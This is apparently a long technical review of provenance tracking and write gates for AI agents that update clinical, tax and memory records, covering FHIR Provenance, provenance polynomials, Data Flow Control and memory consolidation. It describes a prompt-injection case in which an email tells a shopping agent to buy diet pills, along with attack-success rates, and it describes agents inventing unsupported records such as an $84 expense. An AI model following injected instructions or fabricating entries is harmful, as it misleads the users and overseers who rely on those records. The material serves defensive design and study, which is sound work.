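The table shows one way to encode the three versions of the penicillin entry in release 5, if an agent writes all of them.

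| How the agent obtained the claim | Verification status | Source named in the entry | Labels | Material listed in Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient said it in a recorded visit | Unconfirmed | The patient | PATAST, AIAST | The transcript, which has its own DICTAST label |
| The agent inferred it from past prescriptions | Unconfirmed | The agent, as a device | AIAST | The prescriptions |
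| An allergy clinic's report states it | Confirmed | The clinic | CLINAST, AIAST | The report |

All three entries have the AIAST label, so a gate that read only this label would treat them alike. The verification status separates the clinic's result from the other two, but the gate has to read the remaining labels or the named source to distinguish the patient's remark from the agent's inference. Provenance is less useful here because HL7 removed the code "derivation" from the ways an entity can contribute to an entry. In release 5 the report and the prescriptions would probably both have the code "source", although the report states the allergy and the prescriptions only suggest it. A hospital could record the difference with its own activity codes for transcription, extraction and inference.

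The inference should wait for a clinician's review, but FHIR's allergy resource has no status for a proposal. Orders for tests and treatments do have such a status. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a design for a bedside system that uses it to store an AI's suggested orders as drafts that a physician must sign. For allergies, a hospital would have to keep the agent's proposals in a separate queue.

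### Whether systems fill in and enforce the fields

There appears to be no published count of how often hospitals fill in Provenance or verification status. They have little reason to, since an allergy entry is valid under the standard without a verification status. One vendor's profile, athenahealth's *Implementation Guide*, requires systems to support a field for the organisation that transmitted the data, but not one for the source material. A receiving hospital could therefore learn who sent an allergy entry without learning what it was based on.

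Even when software records the source of text, readers may not see it. In a letter quoted by Healthcare IT News, Wang, Khanna and Najafi note that the character-by-character log they used was hidden by default. A clinician had to choose to display it.

Development time may not be the main obstacle. Malte Sussdorff, a developer who has put HL7's AI guide into use at two German medical practices with about ten doctors, told the August meeting that an AI coding agent needed about an hour to connect the guide to the product, and implementation took another day. The system turns speech into text, replaces identifying details, and has a language model suggest entries, which a doctor approves before the software saves them with Provenance. It also stores the transcript as a separate entry with a dictation label and Provenance. The draft guide gives no instructions for recording such chains of AI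 steps, so other developers may record them differently. This is one developer's account of a small installation, and a large hospital with older software would probably find the work harder.

The German system's write gate prompts a doctor about every suggestion, whatever its source. Other systems' write restrictions also ignore source class. *New Horizons for Consumer-Mediated Health Information Exchange* reports that most patient apps can only read the health record, except for low-risk functions such as scheduling. This restriction depends on the channel, so it would block both a patient's own guess and a specialist's report that the patient forwarded through the app.

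HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* lists automatic validation rules whose violation counts as an error. One requires an allergy entry to have a clinical status, such as active or resolved, unless someone entered the allergy by mistake. This rule checks only whether two fields are consistent, so a model's guess marked "confirmed" would pass if the entry also had a clinical status. The AI guide requires receiving systems to recognise the AIAST label but contains no instruction to refuse or hold back anything because of it. None of these systems refuses a write because of how the writer learned the claim.

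### Attributable and original records

Medicines regulators have stricter expectations. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2018 guidance on data integrity in drug manufacturing, data should be attributable, legible, recorded at the time, original or a true copy, and accurate. Similar principles apply to the records behind clinical trials. These principles do not generally govern everyday hospital notes, but they are a useful standard for judging what an agent writes.

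"Attributable" means a reader can tell who or what produced an entry. A paragraph copied into a colleague's note without its author's name is not attributable, and neither is an entry an AI agent makes under a doctor's account. An entry can meet the requirement if the agent field in Provenance names both the software and the person who approved its work.

A requirement to cite the original source is harder to meet when the source is speech, because the recording is the original and a scribe's reworded draft is not a true copy of it. Hospitals also have privacy reasons not to keep recordings. According to *For the record*, scribe products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. A Provenance resource can still cite a deleted transcript, since HL7 does not require its references to point to retrievable content. The entry would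 then appear to have a source that nobody could check. One compromise is to keep only the passages that support entries about allergies, medications and diagnoses, and the sentences around them.

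## Calculating trust in a record from its lineage

FHIR's Provenance resource can list the material behind an entry, but a write gate must also calculate how much to trust a claim that rests on several sources of different quality. Database researchers have worked on this calculation since about 2000. They mostly study queries, which are fixed instructions for computing new records from stored ones, so software can trace exactly how each result came about. An AI agent's writes are less orderly, but the database work still shows precisely what a gate could calculate from a complete lineage.

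### Why-, where- and how-provenance

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists. Where-provenance is the location the query copied a value from.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel website that has one table of agencies and another of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The results include BayTours, which has boat tours to Santa Cruz and Monterey. Its why-provenance consists of two sets of records, either of which would be enough to put it there: its agency entry with the Santa Cruz tour, or its agency entry with the Monterey tour. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single field in its agency entry, because the tour table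 has no phone numbers.

In a medical chart, the where-provenance of the word "rash" in an allergy entry might be one line of a transcript. The why-provenance would also include the appointment record that linked the transcript to this patient. If that link is wrong, the entry quotes the transcript accurately but is in the wrong chart.

How-provenance adds the way in which the inputs combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, found that ordinary algebra can express it.

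### Provenance polynomials

Give every stored record its own letter. If a result needs two records together, multiply their letters. If either of two derivations would produce the result, add them. With *a* for the agency's entry, *s* for the Santa Cruz tour and *m* for the Monterey tour, the provenance of BayTours is

*a·s + a·m*

The agency's entry appears in both terms, so the result depends on it completely, while either tour could disappear without changing the answer.

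The polynomial's coefficients also count the ways a query can produce a result, and its exponents count how many times each way uses a record. In an example from Green and colleagues, one result has the provenance 2*s*² + *rs*. The query can produce it in three ways, two of which use record *s* twice and one of which uses *r* and *s* together. Another result of the same query has the provenance 2*r*² + *rs*. A list of contributing records would be the same for both results: *r* and *s*. If *r* turns out to be unreliable and the system replaces it with 0, the first polynomial becomes 2*s*², so that result still has support, but the second becomes 0. A gate that used only the list could not determine which result to keep.

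The letters can stand for several kinds of value, as long as "multiply" and "add" follow most of the familiar rules of arithmetic. In particular, *a*·(*s* + *m*) must equal *a*·*s* + *a*·*m*. Such a system is called a commutative semiring. The table applies three semirings to BayTours.

| Meaning of each letter | Both needed | Either suffices | Value of *a·s + a·m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies of the record | Multiply | Add | 2 derivations, with one copy of each record |
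| Whether the record is still valid | And | Or | Still valid if the Santa Cruz tour is withdrawn |
| Trust level from 1 to 3 | Take the lower | Take the higher | Level 2, if *a* = 2, *s* = 1 and *m* = 3 |

Green and colleagues proved that a system can compute the polynomial once, substitute the values later, and get the same result as running the query on those values from the start. A hospital that lost confidence in one of its scribes could therefore recalculate the trust level of every dependent entry without repeating the queries.

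The last row of the table refines the inheritance rule by taking the lowest label within each derivation and then keeping the highest of these labels. This is more accurate than taking the lowest label among all three records, which would give BayTours level 1 even though the derivation through Monterey does not use the level 1 record.

The number of derivations is poor evidence that a record can be trusted. Cheney and colleagues show that adding a redundant condition to a query can change a result's polynomial from *t* to *t*² + *t·t′*, where *t′* is another record, without changing the answer. This raises the number of derivations from one to two, but the trust level stays the same because the second derivation can never have a higher level than *t*.

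### Counting one statement twice

Probabilities are harder to handle than trust levels. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy during a recorded visit, and software transcribes the statement correctly with probability 0.9. Two entries derive from the transcript, a coded allergy that the coder gets right with probability 0.8 and a typed note that the typist gets right with probability 0.95. Errors in the three steps are independent. The hospital's gate accepts the claim if the probability that at least one entry reports the patient's words correctly is 0.95 or more.

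A program that treats the entries as independent sources would calculate as follows:

- the coded entry is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72;
- the typed note is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855;
- both are wrong with probability 0.28 × 0.145 ≈ 0.041;
- at least one is correct with probability 1 − 0.041 = 0.959.

The claim passes when it should fail, because both entries are wrong if the software misheard the patient. With *h* for hearing, *c* for coding and *t* for typing, the lineage is *h·c + h·t* = *h*·(*c* + *t*). Hearing succeeds with probability 0.9, and at least one of the two later steps succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. The correct answer is therefore 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the claim fails.

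The two forms of the polynomial are algebraically equal but gave different numbers because the usual formula for "at least one", *p* + *q* − *pq*, breaks the rule that multiplication distributes over addition. Probabilities combined this way don't form a semiring, so a program can't simply substitute them for the letters. Green and colleagues adopted a solution from earlier work on probabilistic databases, in which each letter stands for an event, such as "the software heard this correctly". The program combines the events and calculates a probability only at the end.

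Copying makes the error worse. If five notes repeat the transcript perfectly, a calculation that treats them as independent gives 0.99999, while the true figure is still 0.9. Hospital notes contain so much copied text that a gate would encounter this constantly. Epistemic Guard, a write gate that requires signed evidence, has a similar problem when it counts independent web sources. The correct calculation also requires both entries to still have a recorded link to the transcript. If someone pasted the text without its source, the shared *h* is missing from the lineage and no formula can restore it.

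Taking the higher of two trust levels avoids double counting, because extra copies at the same level don't raise the result. Agreement between independent sources at the same level doesn't raise it either, so promotion needs a separate rule. Trust levels also don't fall over a long chain of rewrites. If each of ten rewriting steps is right with probability 0.95, all ten are right only about 60% of the time, but if every step has the same trust level, the result has that level too.

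Exact probabilities can take a lot of computation. In *h*·(*c* + *t*) each letter occurs once, so if the inputs are independent, one pass of arithmetic is enough. *Lineage processing over correlated probabilistic databases* shows that when the stored records are lightly correlated, computing probabilities for even lineages this simple can be #P-complete, which puts it in a class of counting problems with no known efficient general method. Software then has to approximate. Götz and Koch (2009) warn in *A Compositional Framework for Complex Queries over Uncertain Data* that even a very close approximation can wrongly keep or drop a record at a threshold. A gate could reduce this risk by asking a person when a score is close to the threshold. These problems don't matter for three letters, but the lineage of a claim that an agent assembled from ten years of notes could have hundreds.

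### Databases that calculate trust

Stanford's Trio, which Widom proposed in *Trio*, was an early attempt to build a working database that manages data, accuracy and lineage together. Its data model, described in *ULDBs* (Benjelloun, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2006), lets a record hold several alternatives, such as "penicillin" or "cephalosporin" where the audio is unclear. Lineage connects the uncertainty of a result to the uncertainty of its inputs. If one result depends on the patient having said "penicillin" and another on "cephalosporin", the system can work out that they are not both true.

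In *Exploiting Lineage for Confidence Computation in Uncertain and Probabilistic Databases*, Das Sarma, Theobald and Widom (2008) proposed calculating confidence from the lineage after the query finishes, instead of during it. The database can then run the query in whatever order is fastest and calculate confidence only for the results that need it. For the patient's statement, the method should give 0.891, because the lineages of both entries lead back to the same *h*.

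*Trust Evaluation of Data Provenance* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2008), from Purdue University, takes a less exact approach that also rates the people and organisations supplying the data. It defines a trust score as the probability that an item is correct. Similar items raise one another's scores, and conflicting items lower them. A source's score is the average of its items' scores, which in turn depend on the scores of their sources, so the program repeats the calculation until the scores stabilise.

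Dai and colleagues recognised the double-counting problem and give less weight to agreement between items that travelled by similar paths. They measure similarity by comparing the lists of parties who handled each item. Two three-step paths that differ in one step have a similarity of 0.67, whichever step differs and however reliable the shared steps are. But the right discount depends on that reliability. If the software recorded the patient's words correctly only half the time, treating the items as independent would inflate the result from 0.495 to 0.685, whereas if it was correct 99.9% of the time, the inflation would be negligible.

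Their treatment of inference is weaker. An item keeps its score when a party passes it on. When a party infers something new, the new item's score is the average of two numbers: the party's own trust score multiplied by an adjustable weight, and the mean score of the inputs. Suppose a party with a score of 0.9 draws a conclusion that needs two facts, with scores of 1.0 and 0.2. With a weight of 1, the conclusion scores 0.75. Even with a weight of 0, it scores 0.3, which is higher than the probability that the weaker fact is true. The polynomial for two facts that are both needed is a product, which could not exceed 0.2.

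Dai and colleagues tested the method on invented location reports because they had no suitable real data. It needed less than two minutes to prepare 50,000 items and under a second to score them. They measured only speed and left evaluating the quality of the scores to future studies.

### Rules for using and changing data

A trust score has no effect until a rule uses it. *Query Processing Techniques for Compliance with Data Confidence Policies* (2009) introduced confidence policies, which set the minimum confidence data must have for a given person to use it in a given task. The paper's system calculates the confidence of each query result from its lineage and withholds results below the minimum. If too few results qualify, it can also look for the way to raise the confidence of the underlying data that takes the fewest resources.

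Lineage shows which check is worth doing. In the allergy example, even if a second person perfectly corrected both the coded entry and the typed note, the score would reach only 0.9. Only replaying the recording can get the claim past 0.95, and if the recording confirms the transcript, the score rises to 0.99.

The minimum trust required can vary with the stakes. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Streaming Data* (Lim, Moon and Bertino, 2010) gives the example of a battlefield network where targeting software should see only high-confidence sensor readings, while engineers looking for faulty sensors also need the doubtful ones.

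Lim, Moon and Bertino calculate the scores by assuming that a reading's history forms a tree. They exclude histories in which data from one sensor reaches a later point by two routes and is combined there, partly because these are rare in sensor networks and partly because comparing them is much slower. The double-counting example has this kind of history, and clinicians who copy notes create such histories every day.

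These policies govern reading. *A Policy-based Approach for Assuring Data Integrity in DBMSs*, by Lim, Dai and Bertino of the same group, presents policies for changes. In its example, a financial company gives each employee a trust level based on past accuracy, and each new entry takes its author's trust level as its confidence. Trainee analysts can add entries but can't modify those with confidence above a set level. Rules inside the database enforce this, so applications can't bypass them.

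This is close to a write gate, but it assigns trust by author, so an agent's guesses would get the same confidence as the facts it had read. To base permission on source, the rule would have to derive confidence from the claim's lineage instead of from the account that wrote it.

Jaehong Park, Dang Nguyen and Ravi Sandhu came closer to this in *A Provenance-based Access Control Model* (2012). Their rules test an object's history and use no scores. In their example of a homework system, a student can replace a piece of work only if they uploaded it and nobody has submitted it yet. The system checks this by following named links in the work's history. A hospital could similarly accept a "confirmed" allergy entry only if an unbroken chain of copying steps leads back to a report from an allergy clinic. Nobody would need to estimate a probability, but the rule would still depend on correctly labelled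 links.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a common vocabulary for describing lineage, in 2013. PROV describes entities (such as documents and records), the activities that use and produce them, and the agents responsible. FHIR's Provenance resource builds on it. PROV lets different systems exchange lineage but does not specify how much to trust a source or how to combine trust in several sources.

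### Choosing the starting numbers

The 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 in the allergy example have to come from outside the calculation. Dai and colleagues base their initial scores on what users already know about each source, then adjust them according to how well the items agree. Agreement between penicillin labels is a poor guide to whether they are correct, because many records repeat the same untested childhood story.

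Published error rates don't settle which probabilities to use either. An average for dictation software is weak evidence of whether a scribe caught one "no" in a noisy room, and estimates for whole notes depend heavily on what counts as an error. Small changes in these probabilities can reverse the gate's decision. If the hearing step is right with probability 0.96 instead of 0.9, the result is 0.9504 and the claim passes.

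The score of 0.891 is also only the probability that at least one entry correctly reports what the patient said. A doctor needs to know whether the patient is allergic, and the patient may be mistaken. Most penicillin allergy labels are wrong, so even a perfect transcript would usually record a false claim. A gate that used the score to mark the allergy "confirmed" would be treating an accurate record of the patient's words as medical evidence.

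Evidence against a claim poses a further difficulty. The polynomials of Green and colleagues cover queries that select and combine records, but not queries where one record cancels another. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, which describes a system that enforces lineage rules inside the query engine, note that there is no universally accepted way to extend the polynomials to such queries. In the basic version, a new record can only add terms, so it can't weaken a claim. A negative test from an allergy clinic should weaken a claim that the patient has the allergy, so a gate needs a separate rule for refuted claims.

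### When a language model rewrites its inputs

A database can write a polynomial for a query because the query specifies which records to combine and how. When a language model turns a transcript and three old notes into one sentence, nothing specifies how they were combined, and the model may have used all four documents, only one or none.

A cautious gate could treat every document the model read as necessary and multiply all their letters. This would rarely overstate the support for a claim, but one doubtful note would lower the trust in everything the agent wrote after reading it, as in Biba's low-water-mark policy. Asking the model which documents it used would be more precise, but it would rely on self-labelling.

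In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the second option. In their simulated conversations, an agent checks software before publishing it and remembers the result. For example, a library might pass because its signing key was valid, but many sessions later the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. During each check, a language model in their system, Tether, records what the result depends on. If one of these dependencies later fails, a program withdraws every result that depends on it, which is equivalent to replacing a letter with 0.

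When the user stated the dependencies in the same session as the check, the model recorded 99.8% of them correctly. With Tether, the agent then published 0.3% of the items that had become unsafe because of a failure elsewhere, compared with 62% when its memory held only separate facts. When the dependencies were stated in a different session, the share published with Tether rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Weaker models also missed more dependencies. The results are encouraging for claims whose basis is stated outright, as in a build log, but clinical conversations are seldom so explicit.

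Even a complete list of inputs does not show whether the model preserved their meaning. A designer could give the rewriting step its own variable, *w*, and multiply by it, so that a sentence drawn from the transcript has the lineage *h·w*. But the right value of *w* depends on the sentence, because scribes handle plain statements better than retractions and hedges. Two notes by the same scribe should share one *w*, because the model may make the same mistake twice. Different products are not fully independent either, since two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested made the thumb-splint error.

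Direct quotation is easier to handle because PROV has a separate relation for it and a program can compare the quoted words with the source character by character. This check doesn't require estimating *w* or relying on a model's account of what it did. A match shows that the words appear in the source, but it doesn't show that the speaker endorsed them.

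## Data Flow Control, a database that checks where each new row came from

Data Flow Control decides whether to allow an agent's write by using a trace of every row that a database query copies. Software can produce this trace for a query, but nobody can say exactly how a language model turned four documents into one sentence. Summers, Mohammed and Wu proposed the system at Columbia University in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), with an early version called FlowGuard. The 2026 version has a fuller policy language and a program, Passant, that enforces the policies on ordinary databases.

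### Plausible rows with no source

The group's main example is an agent that prepares tax deductions for a US business. The agent can read a table of receipts and must fill an empty table of expenses, one row per receipt. One column gives the percentage of business use, which the example treats as the share the filer deducts. Suppose the agent adds $84 for printer paper without a supporting receipt. The row still has a sensible item, a plausible price and a valid percentage.

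Access control cannot stop this write, because adding expenses is the agent's job. Integrity constraints, the rules a database applies to stored values, can reject a negative price or a percentage above 100, but the printer paper expense breaks no such rule. The PostgreSQL database does not support conditions on a new row that refer to data in other tables. Its documentation suggests foreign keys for some of these cases. A foreign key would require every expense to have the number of an existing receipt. That would block the printer paper expense if the agent had also made up the receipt number, but not if it had used the number of a real receipt for another purchase.

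An audit log would accurately record which account added the row and when. But the entry would look the same as one for a genuine expense, and somebody would have to read it before the tax return was filed.

A different problem is enforcing the US rule that a business can generally deduct only half the cost of a meal. DAPLab's *data flow control data safety guarantees for agents* (2026), a post by the Columbia laboratory where the group works, explains why the usual controls fail here too. The agent has to read every receipt to find the deductions, so nobody can hide the meals from it. A condition on the expenses table cannot use the category, because that is stored in the receipts table. A trigger, a small program that the database runs after each change, could look the category up, but Summers and colleagues consider triggers too heavy for such rules and hard to reason about.

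### The parts of a policy

A Data Flow Control policy specifies a source table, a sink (the table the agent writes to), a constraint, and an action to take if the constraint fails. The table shows the policies for unsupported expenses and for meals.

| Part of the policy | Every expense needs a receipt | At most half of a meal |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | Receipts, marked REQUIRED | Receipts |
| SINK | Expenses | Expenses |
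| CONSTRAINT | The expense has the same number as the receipt it came from | The receipt is not for a meal, or the percentage is 50 or less |
| ON FAIL | KILL (cancel the whole query) | REMOVE (drop the row) |

Suppose receipt 3 is for a steak dinner and the agent sends this query:

```
INSERT INTO Expenses (id, item, cost, biz_use)
SELECT id, item, cost, 100
FROM Receipts
WHERE id = 3
```

The new row comes from one receipt and has the same number, so it satisfies the receipt policy. It fails the meal policy because the receipt's category is "Meal" and the percentage is 100. The database drops the row and the agent receives a warning.

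The agent could also type the dinner's details into the query as fixed values, without reading the receipts table. The meal policy would then not apply, because a policy with an ordinary source covers only queries that read that source. Marking the source as REQUIRED makes every write to the expenses table fail unless the new row comes from at least one receipt. DAPLab points out that this blocks even a typed row whose values match a real receipt.

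The receipt policy can still let altered data through because it compares only receipt numbers. A query could read receipt 3, keep its number, and replace the item and cost with "printer paper" and 84. The row would pass because it has a receipt in its lineage and the numbers match. To prevent this, the policy would also have to require the item and cost to match. The policy language allows such conditions, as well as looser ones, such as that the cost may not rise by more than 20% between the receipt and the new row.

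Policies can also consult tables that contribute nothing to the new row. In the tax example, a privacy policy requires any released figure to combine receipts from at least two users, unless the person running the query is an administrator. The policy looks up that person's role in the database's list of users. Checking where a row came from does not make up for giving the agent too powerful an account. In the group's walkthrough, the agent has inherited an administrator's role, so the privacy policy lets it through.

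### Running the check inside the query

One way to enforce these policies would be to record the full lineage of every result and then test it. This can be extremely slow, so Passant rewrites the query so that the check happens while the query runs. For the steak dinner, a simplified version of the result is:

```
INSERT INTO Expenses (id, item, cost, biz_use)
SELECT id, item, cost, 100
FROM Receipts
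WHERE id = 3
  AND (cat <> 'Meal' OR 100 <= 50)
```

The last line is false for a meal, so the query inserts nothing. Because the rewriting happens outside the database, the database needs no changes.

Queries that combine many rows need more work. If a query calculates average spending by city and a policy requires each average to include data from at least two users, Passant adds a count of distinct users to the query. It then drops the averages with too few users and deletes the extra column. Counts, sums and maximums can be built from partial results, in the same way as the provenance polynomials of Green and colleagues, so the system never has to store the lineage itself.

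The polynomials also show why a policy must not depend on how the database carries out a query. The database's optimizer chooses the order of the steps, and its choice may change from one run to the next. Suppose a result combines record *a* with each of two records, *b* and *c*. If the database matches the records first and adds them up afterwards, the provenance is *a·b* + *a·c*. If it adds first, the provenance is *a*·(*b* + *c*). The two expressions are equal, but a rule that counted products would find two in the first and one in the second, so it might accept a write one day and refuse the same write the next. Summers and colleagues therefore define policies over the multiplied-out form, which is the same whatever order the optimizer chooses.

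### Speed, and language models as checkers

Ang and colleagues tested Passant on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, and report almost no slowdown across five database engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. On DuckDB, Passant added less than 10% to the running time of every query except one, whose structure it had to change. Perm, an earlier approach that adds the lineage to the query's results, slowed two of the queries by 2,000–75,000%. SmokedDuck, a modified version of DuckDB that records lineage as it runs, slowed two others by 300–700%.

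These queries read large tables, whereas an agent that updates a record usually makes small writes. The group also tested 1,000 small updates in which an item could move only between certain states. Because these updates were so fast, the check took up a noticeable part of the total time, but it was still about a hundred times faster than asking GPT-5.2 whether each update was allowed.

GPT-5.2 judged all 1,000 updates correctly, as did Passant. Language models did much worse when the answer depended on the data behind a query. DAPLab asked GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model whether queries broke the meal rule. Each setting had ten queries, half of which broke it. Accuracy never exceeded 50%, and GPT-5.5 reached that level by rejecting everything. Ang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 check 13 queries against simple rules, such as a limit on an average. The models had an F1 score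 of 0.4, where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms.

The tests are small, and their results depend partly on what the models were shown. In the tax test, the models received the policy, the query and its results, but not the lineage. A newer model that was given the receipts would probably do better, but it would still take seconds to do a check that the database can do with almost no overhead, and nobody could guarantee its answer.

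### A policy for the allergy entry

The same language could protect an allergy list. The following policy is a hypothetical example and does not come from the Columbia group or any hospital.

```
SOURCE REQUIRED ClinicReports
SINK ConfirmedAllergies
CONSTRAINT ConfirmedAllergies.report_id = ClinicReports.id
  AND ConfirmedAllergies.patient_id = ClinicReports.patient_id
  AND ConfirmedAllergies.substance = ClinicReports.substance
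  AND ClinicReports.result = 'positive'
ON FAIL KILL
```

An agent that inferred a penicillin allergy from old prescriptions could not enter it as confirmed, because its query would not draw on a clinic report. A query that drew on another patient's report would fail too. In this language, a plain comparison also requires a single value, so a row that merged two reports would fail.

REQUIRED covers every write to the sink, so if all allergies were in one table, the policy would also refuse the patient's own remark, which the hospital wants to keep as a provisional entry. The illustration therefore assumes a separate table for confirmed allergies. On failure, the policy could also call a function that the hospital supplies, which might change "confirmed" to "unconfirmed" and let the row through. The write gate's other option is to ask a person. The group has built a version in which users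 decide what happens to a failed row, but has not yet reported any tests of it.

Data Flow Control is much weaker for provisional entries, because their policy would have to require a passage from the visit transcript. The transcript is prose, with no column for the substance, so the agent has to read the passage and type "penicillin" into the query. The database can confirm that the query used the passage and that the word occurs there, but not that the patient said they were allergic.

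For the clinic report, the policy is a strong check if the clinic's own system entered the result in the database. If a language model entered it from a scanned letter, however, the policy would accept any misreading as confirmed. The tax agent has the same weakness, since a steak dinner filed under "office supplies" escapes the limit on meals. A policy can call a language model to judge whether a receipt looks like a meal, and the database will always run this check, but the result is as uncertain as any other judgement by the model.

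### Several queries in a row

Passant checks one query at a time. If an agent copies receipts into a temporary table and then copies that table into expenses, the second query does not reference the receipts. The meal policy would not apply, so the steak dinner would get through at 100%. The receipt policy would block the second query, even if every row was genuine. DAPLab lists this among the problems it is working on. One possible solution is a trust label that stays with each stored item, as in TMA-NM, a design for agent memory.

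An agent that is allowed to write to the receipts table could invent a receipt and derive an expense from it. The policy therefore protects the expenses only if something else protects the receipts. A chain of tables needs either a rule at every link or a first table that the agent cannot change.

An agent can also combine the results of several queries to learn something that no single query is allowed to reveal. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel costs and then for the same total without one employee. Each total covers several people, but subtracting the second from the first gives that employee's spending. *FactGate* (Minmin Wu, 2026) addresses this kind of accumulation by limiting the number of distinct facts an agent can read across all its queries. The limit doesn't restrict what the agent can write, and queries under it took 22 to 144 times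 as long as direct ones.

Like the provenance polynomials, Passant is limited to queries in which extra data can add results but never remove them. This rules out queries hospitals would often want, such as one for patients with an allergy label and no negative test.

### From database queries to an agent's actions

Most agents don't only query databases. They also send emails, fill in forms and call other programs. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to these actions. Its system represents the agent's whole session as tables, with one table for each tool's inputs and another for its outputs. When the agent calls a tool, the system treats the request as a new row in the input table and checks it against the policies before the tool runs.

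In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. The agent finds the shirt in the order history and puts it in the basket. It then opens an email to get a verification code, and the email contains an instruction to buy diet pills. A request to buy the pills looks like any other purchase, but the system blocks it because the product number comes from the email and the policy requires one from the order history.

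The system then sends the agent a message with the rule it broke, an explanation and the tables it may use. The agent has to repeat the request as a query that selects the values from those tables. This avoids self-labelling, because the database fetches the product number from the order history instead of relying on the agent's statement that it came from there. The method works for values that the agent copies, such as product numbers and addresses, but the database cannot fetch a sentence that the agent has composed itself.

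Summers and colleagues tested the system on four sets of tasks with five open-weight models. Most of the tasks contain planted instructions or private data that the agent should not reveal. Depending on the set of tasks, the average attack success rate across the models was 30–74% without a defence and 0.2–14% with the system. With the system, the share of tasks that the agents completed rose by up to 12.7 percentage points. On one set, AgentDyn, they also compared the system with nine other defences, using Qwen3 235B. With the system, the model completed 61% of the tasks and no attack succeeded. With each of the other defences, either many attacks succeeded or the model completed far fewer tasks.

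Summers and colleagues ran the AgentDyn tasks with the same rules and three different responses to a violation, and found that the message to the agent mattered a great deal.

| Response to a violation | Change in tasks completed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the session | −36.2 points |
| Report only that the agent broke a security policy | −10.5 points |
| Explain the broken rule and name the permitted sources | +6.5 points |

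Attacks almost never succeeded under any of the three. This suggests that a write gate wastes much of the agent's work when it refuses a write without giving a reason, and that giving a reason can recover that work. However, these agents were under attack, and a message naming the right source may help less when the agent has made an honest mistake and no such source exists.

The headline figures are weaker evidence for lineage tracking than they appear, because Summers and colleagues did not measure how much of the protection came from each kind of policy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the policies for each task from a few examples, and people checked them. Of the six it wrote for the task "buy a smart watch", five forbid an action that the task does not need, such as sending money or changing the password. The sixth requires the product number to occur somewhere in the text of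 a search result that mentions a smart watch. AgentDyn also places planted instructions in the same documents as information that the agent needs. Tracing a value to its document cannot separate the two, so the system relies on a language model to spot the instructions.

Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks on AgentDojo, another of the test sets, because some policies were too strict and blocked safe actions. On AgentLeak, leaks fell by 66.9 points on average, but nobody scored whether the agents completed their tasks, so some of the improvement could come from less useful answers.

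The group left out the leading closed models because the planted instructions in three of the four task sets consistently failed against them even without a defence. The open question for these models is how often they write something unsupported when nobody is attacking them. The task sets hardly measure this, since they mostly score whether the agent took a forbidden action or revealed private data. The results would rarely show an unsupported $84 entry for printer paper that an agent added to the accounts in good faith.

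## Two experiments on how stored facts lose their source

An agent can write an unsupported entry in good faith if its own memory has recorded someone's passing remark as fact. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested when this happens, whether agents act on the result, and what helps prevent it.

### From a remark to a fact

Rereading every past conversation before each task would be slow and expensive, so memory products condense conversations into short facts. The agent retrieves only the facts that seem relevant to its task, so each fact has to make sense without the original conversation.

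In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave the memory product mem0 a message that was mostly about a broken coffee machine but mentioned that "Alice made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Replacing "last Friday" with a date was sensible, since an agent might read the entry months later, but the entry no longer shows that it rests on an aside in a chat. An agent deciding which files Alice may open will treat it as a statement of her current rights.

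Kwon (2026) points out in *Explicit, Not Longer* that developers tune memory systems for length, speed and retrieval quality, and that all three reward dropping words that do not carry the answer. Hedges and source names are often such words, so memory systems tend to drop them.

Repeated rewriting probably makes the problem worse. *Memory Is a Derivation* followed memories through several rounds of consolidation by two models. After the first extraction, 12–16% of the memories had changed in certainty or status, for example from a plan to something already under way. By the fourth round, 78–93% had. Other conditions varied between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory, but did much worse as it kept consolidating its notes.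 Comparisons using the same experiences suggested that the rewriting was the cause.

### Confident wording and weak hedges

In Kwon's main task, an agent decides who may use a company's resources. The four levels of clearance are viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory wrongly lists her as an admin. For each request, the agent can grant access, deny it or escalate the decision to a person. Kwon tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

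Kwon first planted the false claim in mem0 and in LangMem, a similar product, using five phrasings. Both products stored all five as plain facts without recording who had made the claim. When Kwon tried four models as mem0's writer, each stored at least four of the five without a mark of uncertainty. A control that saved every message word for word kept a record of the speaker each time.

Kwon describes this as the removal of hedges, but the planted sentences had no hedges to remove. For example, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" is casual but not tentative. The main measure counted an entry as laundered if it stated the claim without mentioning a source, and the control passed because it put "user:" in front of each message. The experiment is therefore good evidence that consolidation removes attribution, but it didn't test whether consolidation also removes expressions of doubt.

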